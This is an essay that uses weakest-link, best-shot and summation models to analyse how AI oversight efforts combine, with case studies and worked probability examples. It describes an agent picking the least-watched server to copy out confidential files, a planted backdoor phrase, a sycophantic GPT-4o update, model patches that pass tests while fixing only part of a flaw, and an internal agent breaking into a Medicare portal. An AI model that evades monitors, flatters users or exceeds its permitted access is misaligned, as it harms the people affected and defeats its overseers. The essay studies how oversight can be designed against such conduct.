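# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation structures in the oversight of AI

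## Oversight as a public good, and three ways that efforts add up

Economists distinguish three ways that separate efforts combine into a protection everyone shares. Under summation, the level of protection is the total of all the efforts. Under weakest link, it depends only on the smallest effort, and under best shot, only on the largest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the three in a 1983 article about how communities pay for things that benefit all their members.

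The same rules apply to oversight of AI, which means looking for problems in AI systems and in what they do, and acting on any that are found. The checkers are developers, outside auditors, government institutes, customers, hobbyists and, increasingly, other AI systems. What one checker finds usually protects people who did not contribute to the search, so each checker has a reason to do less than would be good for all of them together. How much less depends partly on which rule applies.

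### Who pays for a test that protects everyone

Suppose ten thousand companies run their customer service on the same AI model. One of them hires an outside tester, who finds a request that makes the model give out other customers' private data. The developer repairs the model, which makes all the companies and their customers safer, including the 9,999 companies that did not hire the tester.

Economists would call the repair a public good because it is both non-rival and non-excludable. It is non-rival because one company's use of the repaired model does not reduce the safety available to others. It is non-excludable because the developer ships one version to everybody and cannot practically withhold the repair from those who did not pay for it. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives the example of a fireworks display, which anyone close enough to see can enjoy without using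 it up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes goods with only one of the two properties. It classes ocean fish stocks as a common good, because nobody can fence them off but each catch reduces them, and satellite networks as a club good, because many people can use them at once but the owner can shut people out.

Suppose the leak would cost each company $100 on average, or $1 million in total, and the test costs $50,000. For the companies together, the test is worth twenty times its price. Yet no ordinary company gains by ordering it, because it would spend $50,000 to save $100. Each does better to wait for somebody else to pay, but if they all wait, nobody runs the test. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

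A company with $80,000 of its own at risk would order the test whatever the others did, and that may be how the tester in the story was hired. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties with enough at stake, and enough resources, to supply a public good by themselves, and they suggest that great powers might play this part in AI safety. This leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the big company will buy only the testing that is worth the price to itself, even where a second round would be well worth the price to the other 9,999.

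Oversight is rarely a pure public good. The boundaries between kinds of goods are neither sharp nor fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out, and the leaky model is an example. Before the developer repairs anything, the tester could sell the report to subscribers, which would make the knowledge a club good for those weeks. The tester's working hours are a private good throughout, since an hour spent on this model can't be spent on another. Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI safety in general. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are rivalrous and excludable, while knowledge from safety research tends to spread. They also expect states to keep some safety tools to themselves, because techniques that make an AI system easier to inspect or more reliable can also help build a more powerful one.

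### The dykes of Anarchia

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals put in. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's best-known counterexample, an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. The sea may rise and destroy the island. Each inhabitant can build a dyke against it, but no authority decides how high. The water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone. A resident who builds a dyke five metres high next to a neighbour's one-metre dyke pays for all five metres but gets only one metre of protection.

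A company that pays nothing for the AI test still receives the repaired model, but a resident of Anarchia cannot free ride on the neighbours' dykes, because anyone who builds nothing drowns along with the rest. The problem on the island is the resident who cares least about floods or can least afford a dyke. That resident's choice sets the level for all the others, who have no reason to build higher.

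Brooks objects that nothing stops a worried resident from building a dyke around their whole plot, including the inland side. Suppose two people share a square island and each owns half, so that each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. The nervous one also builds a wall down the middle of the island, which adds one more side, and is then safe whatever the other does. The relaxed one can use that wall too, and needs to build only along the coast. Together they build five sides of dyke, when four would have protected both if they had agreed on a common height. So Anarchia need not be a pure weakest-link case, and part of the gain from acting together is that nobody has to build the middle wall.

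The AI equivalent of a wall down the middle is a filter that a bank puts on everything a rented model produces for the bank's customers, because it distrusts the existing checks on the model. The filter makes the bank less dependent on the least careful checker elsewhere, but if a thousand banks each build the same one, the effort is wasteful in just the way Brooks describes. It also works only for harms that would reach the bank through its own use of the model, so it doesn't help if somebody else uses the same model to break into the bank's network.

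### The three formulas

Each party i puts in effort xᵢ, and all n parties share the protection X. Economists call the rule that turns the efforts into X an "aggregation technology" or a "social composition function"; we call it a "structure". Three parties who put in 1, 2 and 5 units of effort get very different amounts of protection under different structures. The structure also determines which parties can increase X by adding a unit of effort.

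| Structure | Formula | X for efforts 1, 2 and 5 | X if the smallest effort rises by 1 | X if the largest effort rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Public red teaming is a plausible case of summation. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws before someone with worse intentions does. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes cooperative exercises of this kind that are open to the public, partly because most people able to do expert testing at scale work for the AI labs themselves. If a thousand participants each spend an afternoon testing a different part of a model's behavior, their findings add up, and each extra afternoon adds about as much as the one before. This depends on participants testing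 different things, because a thousand people who all try the same ten tricks accomplish no more than one person would.

Oversight has a weakest-link structure when, for example, an AI agent works across forty servers, each monitored by a different team, and can tell which team is the most careless. If the agent starts copying out confidential files, it will get away with as much as that team lets through, and better monitoring on the other thirty-nine servers changes nothing. Much the same holds for the electrical grids, oil pipelines and computer networks in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, where the failure of a single component may be enough to disable the whole system. The AI example is a weakest-link case partly because the agent can choose its server. If the trouble broke out on a random server, the chance of catching it would depend on the average quality of the monitoring,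 and a better team on any server would help.

The best-shot structure fits a search for one particular thing. Suppose someone has planted a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave, and five institutes are looking for it and will publish it if they find it. As soon as one succeeds, the developer can remove the fault, and the other four searches add nothing. Strictly speaking, protection equals the most thorough effort only if the other institutes never find anything that the most thorough one misses.

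Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the scheme to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian illustrates all three structures with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total labour of its builders. The wall may instead vary in height, so that only its lowest point counts, or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest counts. In Varian's model, efforts first combine into a single quantity (their sum, minimum or maximum), which then determines the probability that the system works, so doubling the labour on a wall need not halve the city's chance of falling.

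### Structures in between

Real cases seldom match one of the three formulas exactly, and Varian expects many systems to mix them. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short note correcting a diagram in the 1983 article, gives a formula that connects two of them. Rank the efforts from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, and give each rank a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

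If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is weakest link. Weights that shrink gradually as the efforts grow give what economists call a weaker-link structure, in which the smallest effort matters most but the others still count. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 1, 2 and 5 yield 3.25, and an extra unit of effort from the weakest party adds four times as much as one from the strongest. The forty servers would have this structure if the agent could guess better than chance, but not know, which ones were poorly watched.

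A better-shot structure reverses these weights, so that the largest effort counts most and smaller ones count for less. The search for the secret phrase becomes a better-shot case if a less skilled team sometimes notices something that the best team missed.

A weighted sum has a similar formula, but each weight belongs to a particular party, whatever that party's rank. An hour from a specialist in biological weapons might count as much as ten hours from a volunteer when the question is whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens. Under a threshold structure, contributions add up but do no good until their total reaches some minimum. Reports of a rare malfunction can follow this structure, because three complaints look like noise and the pattern becomes visible only once a few hundred are in the same database.

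Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, consider the intermediate forms, weaker-link and better-shot goods, common in dealings between countries. Their examples include atmospheric monitoring and dike building, even though dike building gave weakest link its name. Buchholz and Sandler's 2021 survey of global public goods, by contrast, classes surveillance for disease outbreaks and for financial crises as weakest link, on the reasoning that an outbreak can begin anywhere and will spread unnoticed from the country that watches least. Surveillance is about as close to oversight of AI as the older literature comes, but atmospheric monitoring is surveillance too, so the two works do not give all surveillance the same label. Whether the weakest-link label fits oversight of AI depends on whether a good monitor in one place can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

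### Earlier applications to AI

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applies economists' thinking about collective action to AI. It reviews the literature and classifies AI problems that need many parties to act by whether the goods involved are rivalrous or excludable, and by whether the outcome depends on a single actor or on some combination of actors. It also distinguishes situations where individual and collective interests conflict from those where they coincide and the parties only have to coordinate. De Neufville and Baum expect collective action to be easier when interests coincide.

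A 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues makes the fullest use of the threefold scheme. Its sixteen authors come from institutions that include Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. They classify AI safety work as a whole, of which oversight is one part. They count the joint development of standards for assessing safety among "aggregate efforts", and compare it to the control of ozone-depleting chemicals, which required the participation of both producing and consuming countries. The weakest-link category covers basic safety capabilities and monitoring systems, which are needed in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI because unsafe work in one place can endanger all the others. The "single best-shot" category covers breakthroughs that everyone could adopt once somebody has made them, such as advances in formal verification,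 the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified. For these, they would concentrate resources on a few key technical problems.

Most of this sorting is sensible, but the first group is open to question. The paper's case for broad participation in standards rests on "regulatory flight", meaning that developers move to wherever the rules are lightest. If developers can move that freely, the laxest country determines how safe everybody is, which makes enforcement a weakest-link problem even though writing a good standard may well be a matter of adding up contributions. The paper can't settle such a case because it offers a framing and a research agenda, with no formal model or measurement of how any particular set of checks combines.

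Deciding such cases matters because two practical questions depend on the structure. The larger question is how much oversight will be missing. In Varian's notation, party i receives a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ, so its expected payoff is P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(X) is the probability that the system works. The equilibrium supply is the amount of oversight that results when every party chooses the effort that is best for itself, given what the others do. The best supply is the amount that maximizes total benefit minus total cost across all parties. The undersupply is how far the equilibrium supply falls short of the best supply, and economists have generally expected it to be milder under weakest link than under summation.

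To address the gap, a funder who can pay for one more unit of effort from the parties in the table should pay the weakest party under weakest link and the strongest under best shot. Under summation, it makes no difference who does the work, so the funder can hire whoever charges least.

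## Deciding what counts as catching a problem

The funder has to know what the effort is for before choosing whom to pay, because "catching a problem" covers at least five jobs: noticing that something is wrong, reporting it to someone with the power to act, deciding to act, stopping the system or holding back its release, and repairing the fault. Different people often do these jobs, and efforts at noticing may combine differently from efforts at repairing.

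The five institutes' search for a secret phrase was a best-shot case only because the developer would remove the fault once any one of them published the phrase. If the developer ignored the published phrase, a better search would protect nobody.

Suppose each job in a company succeeds 90% of the time when the one before it has succeeded, except that managers decide to act on only half of the reports they receive. The share of problems that reach a repair is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33%. Better testers who noticed 99% of problems would raise it to 36%, while managers who acted on 90% of reports would raise it to 59%. The share can't exceed the success rate of the worst job, so the jobs work much like links in a chain, even where the efforts within a single job add up.

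The structure also depends on whom the oversight should protect, which may be the users of one system, one company, one country or the whole world. The same job, such as repairing software flaws, can be best shot at one scope and weakest link at another.

### Flaws that AI finds faster than people repair them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic also runs its models on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Because the flaws are in ordinary software, this is more an example of oversight by AI than of oversight of AI. But it involves the same jobs, and Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard that tracks the findings from one job to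 the next.

| Step | Total on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Noticing went well, and for any one flaw it is close to best shot. Confirming that a candidate is real is slower. Six outside firms reproduce the candidates by hand, and they judged 94.2% of those they checked to be real flaws. Confirmation is nearly pure summation, since each additional qualified person can take the next candidate in the queue. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, sometimes because they had asked for everything, which left the maintainers to confirm the flaws themselves.

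Repair fell behind. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, the public register behind the dashboard, 217 were flaws marked fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

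Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". Neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic is neutral, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic is counting the results of its own project. But on either count, most reports have not yet led to a repair.

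Maintainers are patching more flaws, but the number left unpatched is also growing. By 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced. The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched reports has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Not all of those reports describe dangerous flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports that came from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Six of the others were of low severity.

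More searching would not help an overworked maintainer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down, and that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find, would lengthen the queue of unpatched flaws. Companies that repair their own code move faster, and they used another Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

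AI may eventually write most of the patches, but finding a flaw and repairing it are different skills. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six complicated flaws. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking something else, and some fixed only part of the problem but still passed the tests. The flaws were hard and newer models may do better, but for now a skilled person has to review the patches.

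The structure of the repair job depends on whether we consider a single library, a company or the whole world. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, and it would have let an attacker forge the certificate that makes a fake bank website look genuine. Repairing the library is a best-shot problem, because one good patch is enough, whoever writes it. A company that runs wolfSSL alongside fifty other programs has a weakest-link problem, because any of them could let an intruder in. The company also has to install the patches, which the dashboard doesn't track. For the whole world, repair is closer to summation, because the damage from break-ins at different companies adds up.

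As with the forty servers, the weakest-link label fits the single company only if attackers can tell which program is the worst maintained. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, only two of which attackers are known to have used. That suggests a milder, weaker-link structure, although the flaws still waiting for a patch may be different, and attackers can also use AI to search for flaws.

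### An update that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a model update went through before release. Automated tests gave good results, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model at length, and some of them felt that this one was "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly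 flagged, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

The testers had partly noticed the problem and reported what they noticed. The failure was in the decision not to act on their reports. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account the same day, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That seems right, but the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI would have had to hold back an update with good scores because of a feeling that nobody could quite explain, and it does not say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

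The good scores were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make the model flatter users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings too, among other things. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on that measure, so the test was likely to miss the flattery that the training had introduced.

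Only OpenAI could make the decision, so from outside there was no structure to classify. With a single party, the sum, minimum and maximum of the efforts are the same number. Inside the company, several checks fed into the decision, and the structure resembled a weighted sum in which the testers' impressions counted for less than the users' ratings. More testers with the same unease might not have changed the outcome. If one tester's objection had been enough to hold the release, protection would have depended on the most perceptive tester, making the structure best-shot. OpenAI later moved some way towards this by promising to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. A system's alarm rule is the number of checkers who must object before it stops, and changing that rule can change the structure even if the checkers stay the same.

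OpenAI stopped and repaired the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, so one repair reached every ChatGPT user.

### A warning that took twelve weeks

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister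 Anthony Albanese calling the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government did not learn of the breach until September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. That was up to 54 days late, and there was no longer an agent to stop, but the hole in the portal was still open and someone else could have used it. OpenAI waited another 29 days, until 10 September, before emailing an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Its staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the hole on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of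 the incident nine days after the email.

Noticing was slow but did happen, and Services Australia began repairs within days of reading the email, but reporting failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A full account is useful, but Services Australia could have started fixing the hole as soon as it knew where to look.

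OpenAI's security team had to tell the agency, somebody at the agency had to read the message and take it seriously, and the agency had to tell the rest of the government. Whether the warning arrives is a weakest-link problem, because it is lost if any one person fails to pass it on. If it does arrive, the delays add up, and a day saved at any stage shortens the total by the same amount. About 38 days passed between 12 August and the day the prime minister's office heard, and OpenAI accounted for 29 of them. Staff watching the agency's inbox around the clock would have saved a day and a half, while a phone call from OpenAI in August could have saved four weeks.

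Until September, only OpenAI seems to have known about the break-in, so nobody else could report it. OpenAI also had little to gain from reporting it early. The open security hole endangered the Australian government and the people whose data it holds, while a prompt report would have brought OpenAI bad publicity sooner. In Varian's notation, the value vᵢ that OpenAI placed on a working system was small compared with everybody else's. Australia's planned regulator could penalise AI companies that fail to report such incidents "rapidly", which would shift some of the loss onto the company responsible for reporting.

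### Questions to answer before classifying

1. **Which harm?** The same ten testers are close to best shot when they all look for one secret phrase, but a weakest link when each guards a different server and the intruder can choose.

2. **Which job, and at what scope?** "Who tests the model?" and "who can withdraw it?" may have different answers, and a company with fifty suppliers may see a weakest link where each supplier sees only its own product.

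3. **Whose failure would be enough?** If any one party's failure lets the harm through, the job is weakest link. If the harm gets through only when every party fails, it is close to best shot. If each failure makes the harm somewhat larger or more likely, it is nearer to summation. Where only one party can do the job, there is nothing to combine, and the thing to examine is how that party makes its decisions.

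4. **Who bears the loss?** A party that would lose little from a failure will tend to put little into preventing it, under any of the three structures. If the people who would lose most cannot do the job themselves, they may have to pay, or compel, somebody who can.

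## Finding the structure from how the checks are connected

The structure of a set of checks depends mostly on whether one alarm is enough to stop a problem and how often different checkers miss the same problems. Anyone who knows both can calculate how much protection the checks give together, instead of guessing whether to label them weakest-link, best-shot or summation.

### When one alarm is enough

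Suppose an outside auditor catches 50% of the problems in an AI model, an automated test catches 30% and a group of volunteers catches 20%. The developer fixes whatever any of them reports. Together they may catch anywhere from 50% to 100% of the problems.

Suppose an auditor catches 50% of the problems, a test catches 30% and volunteers catch 20%. Together they catch 50% if the test and the volunteers find only problems that the auditor also finds. The misses are then nested, and only the best checker counts, so this is a best-shot case. They catch 100% if no two of them find the same problem. If the checks are independent, the total lies in between. A problem the auditor missed is then no harder for the test or the volunteers than any other problem. The auditor misses 50% of the problems, the test misses 70% of those, and the volunteers miss 80% of what remains. All three miss 0.5 × 0.7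 × 0.8 = 28%, so together they catch 72%.

For any number of checkers with catch rates p₁ to pₙ, the combined share has a floor and a ceiling:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ share caught ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

If the misses are independent, the share is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Assuming independence becomes riskier as the number of checks grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the failure rate stays at 10%, and nine of the ten are useless. They also compare seven actual safety techniques with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, such as a developer's unwillingness to accept a less capable system for the sake of safety. They tentatively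 conclude that many of the techniques share weak points.

Their analysis is theoretical and concerns training and designing AI systems more than checking them, but their advice applies to checkers too. They would often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest to one that fails less often. If the auditor catches 50% of the problems, a second checker who catches only 10%, all of them new, raises the total to 60%. A second checker who catches 40% adds nothing if the auditor also catches all of those.

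### Independent checks add up

The 72% came from a multiplication, but independent checking is summation in disguise. Give each checker a score

hᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The auditor scores 0.69, the test 0.36 and the volunteers 0.22, which makes 1.27 in total. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the share that the checkers catch together is

1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

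and 1 − exp(−1.27) is 72% again. This has the same form as Varian's P(X), with the total score as X.

The score h measures effective effort. If each hour of searching finds the same fraction of the remaining problems, each hour adds the same amount to h. One unit of h catches 63% of the problems, two units catch 86% and three catch 95%. A unit is worth the same whoever supplies it, but this is hard to see from the catch rates because a ten-point increase takes more units when the starting rate is higher. Raising the auditor's catch rate from 50% to 60% takes 0.22 units, while raising the volunteers' rate from 20% to 30% takes 0.13.

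The same curve appears in search theory. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) uses it for the chance of finding a target in the place where it really is, so searching elsewhere does not raise that chance. Suppose a fault is in one of two halves of a system, and an auditor is 80% sure that it is in the first half. By Hong's formula, the auditor should spend the first 1.39 units of effort entirely on the first half. That lowers the chance of an undiscovered fault there to 20%, the same as in the second half, and the auditor should then divide any further effort equally.

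A plan that is best given the searcher's beliefs can therefore do badly if those beliefs are wrong. If two auditors share the 80% belief and have 1.39 units each, they will find a fault in the first half 94% of the time and will never find one in the second. If they hold opposite beliefs, they will find a fault in either half 75% of the time. So two auditors with the same training may miss the same faults even if they never speak to each other.

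Many groups of checkers probably fall somewhere between nested and independent. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse a family of structures that differ in a single number, ρ (rho). With equal weights, the formula is

X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the formula is summation. As ρ rises, X approaches the largest effort, and as ρ falls far below zero, X approaches the smallest. For the three scores, a ρ of 2 gives an X of 0.81, which means the checkers catch 56% of the problems. This is closer to best shot than to summation. The formula makes it easier to predict what the parties will do, but actual misses may not follow it, and the ρ that comes closest for a given group can only be found by measurement.

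### When every checkpoint must hold

A developer wants to keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from leaking. They could leak through the office, the cloud provider or a contractor, and a leak through any one of these is enough to expose them. In a given month, the check at the office has a 90% chance of preventing a leak there, the one at the cloud provider 80% and the one at the contractor 70%.

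If the failures are nested, the office and the cloud provider have leaks only in months when the contractor has one too. The weights are then safe in 70% of months, exactly as the weakest-link formula predicts. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. At worst, the failures all fall in different months. They then spoil 10%, 20% and 30% of the months, which leaves 40%. For checkpoints that hold with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the limits are

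max(0, q₁ + … + qₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ probability that all hold ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ)

A chain of checkpoints is therefore weaker than its weakest link unless the failures are nested, meaning that the other checkpoints fail only when the weakest one does. The difference is small for two or three good checkpoints and large for many. If forty checkpoints each hold 99% of the time and fail independently, they all hold together only 67% of the time, compared with 99% for the weakest alone.

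Taking logarithms gives a sum here too, but of weaknesses instead of efforts. The three checkpoints have weaknesses −ln(qᵢ) of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, which sum to 0.69, and exp(−0.69) is 50%. Improving the contractor's checkpoint by ten percentage points would raise the total from 50% to 58%, and improving the office's by the same amount would raise it to 56%. This is a mild weaker-link case. Under nested failures, improving the office's checkpoint would not raise the total at all.

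Engineers describe components as "in series" if the system fails when any of them fails, and "in parallel" if it fails only when all of them do. A ring of dykes is a series system, as TU Delft's *System Reliability* explains, and building a second ring inside the first puts the two rings in parallel. When components tend to fail together, a parallel system becomes less reliable but a series system becomes more reliable. If one storm tends to breach both rings, the second ring is worth less. But if the weak segments of a single ring all tend to fail in the same storm, the land floods less often than if each failed in a different one. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, Hausken (2002) combined series and parallel models with the economics of public goods by asking who would pay for reliability in series, parallel and summation systems.

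### How many checkers must object

If any checker can stop a system, any checker's false alarm can stop it too. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher one, so a project needs the approval of both.

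Suppose two managers review updates to an AI model, and each approves 80% of the good updates and 30% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent and either manager can release an update, users get 96% of the good updates and 51% of the bad. If both must approve, users get 64% of the good ones and 9% of the bad. The two rules give different results only when the managers disagree, which happens with 32% of the good updates and 42% of the bad, so the choice depends on whether releasing the disputed updates would do more good than harm. If nine updates in ten are good, the disputed updates include about seven good ones for each bad one. Requiring both approvals is then worthwhile only if a bad update does more than about seven times as much harm as a good one does good.

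Sah and Stiglitz prove that requiring both managers to approve is equivalent to letting either one veto, assuming that coordination costs nothing. They point out, though, that a veto has to reach the other units before it can work. An unread email holds up a release that needs two approvals, but not one that goes ahead unless somebody objects. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal, for example, sat in an inbox for 36 hours.

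Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of n members, at least k of whom must agree. If each member objects with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least k objections is

P = C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + C(n, k+1)pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + … + pⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. The formula works for right and wrong objections alike. Take five checkers who each catch 30% of faulty systems and object by mistake to 5% of sound ones.

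| Objections needed to stop a system | Faulty systems stopped | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

Under majority rule, the group here catches barely half as many faulty systems as any one member would alone. The best rule depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 20 systems in 1,000 are faulty. Requiring one objection instead of two to stop a system would stop about seven more faulty systems and 200 more sound ones, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a faulty system is at least 28 times as bad as stopping a sound one. Requiring two objections instead of three is worthwhile if missing a faulty system is more than about 3.4 times as bad.

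In the 1988 model, majority rule is best in the special case where each member's two kinds of error are equally likely and acting on a randomly chosen case would, on average, bring neither gain nor loss. Sah and Stiglitz also find that the required number of votes should grow with the committee, but by less than the number of new members. An organisation that keeps adding checkers while letting any one of them stop a release will eventually stop almost everything. With ten of the checkers in the table, it would halt 40% of sound systems.

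The alarm rule also determines whether overlap helps or hurts. If the developer acted only when the auditor, the test and the volunteers all flagged a problem, it would act on 20% of the problems under nested misses, when the volunteers' finds are a subset of everyone else's, but on only 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3% under independence. Requiring unanimity creates a weakest-link structure, in which the checker that finds the fewest problems limits how many the developer acts on.

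### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act has an alarm rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd and matches it to a database. Under the current text of Article 14(5), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is due to apply from December 2027.

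Because a match needs both confirmations, either person can stop a wrong one. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. Suppose each person rejects 80% of wrong matches and, by mistake, 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, together they stop 96% of wrong matches but also lose 19% of correct ones. The rule doesn't help when the software fails to recognise someone, because people review only the matches it proposes.

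However, both reviewers look at the same pair of pictures, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of the wrong matches are obvious and everyone rejects them, while the other half are close lookalikes that each person rejects 60% of the time. Each person still rejects 80% overall, but 8% of the wrong matches now get past both, twice as many as if their misses were independent. Separate verification stops one reviewer from copying the other, but it does not make lookalikes easier to spot.

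*Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the burden of the rule. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. Two colleagues with the same training, one of whom has been operating the system all day, would satisfy the rule but might still make much the same mistakes.

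A second reviewer may also change how the first one behaves. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that when decision makers choose their own standards, each bureau in a hierarchy sets a lower bar than a firm in a polyarchy, because it knows that the other bureau checks too. This is a sensible response, and a hierarchy can still perform well with it. But a regulator who measured the error rate of people confirming matches alone, and squared it to predict the error rate of pairs, would probably overestimate how well the pairs would do.

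The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A second confirmation takes time, which can matter when the police are looking for someone dangerous. Yet a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception may remove the second check in some of the cases where an error does the most harm.

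### An opponent who chooses where to act

The forty servers form a weakest link only if the agent can tell which team is the most careless. The less it knows about the teams, the closer the structure is to summation. Suppose the guards at three posts catch 90%, 80% and 70% of the trouble there. They catch 80% of the trouble that breaks out at a random post, but only 70% if an opponent knows the three rates and goes to the third post. An opponent who finds the weakest post half the time and otherwise picks at random has a 75% chance of getting caught.

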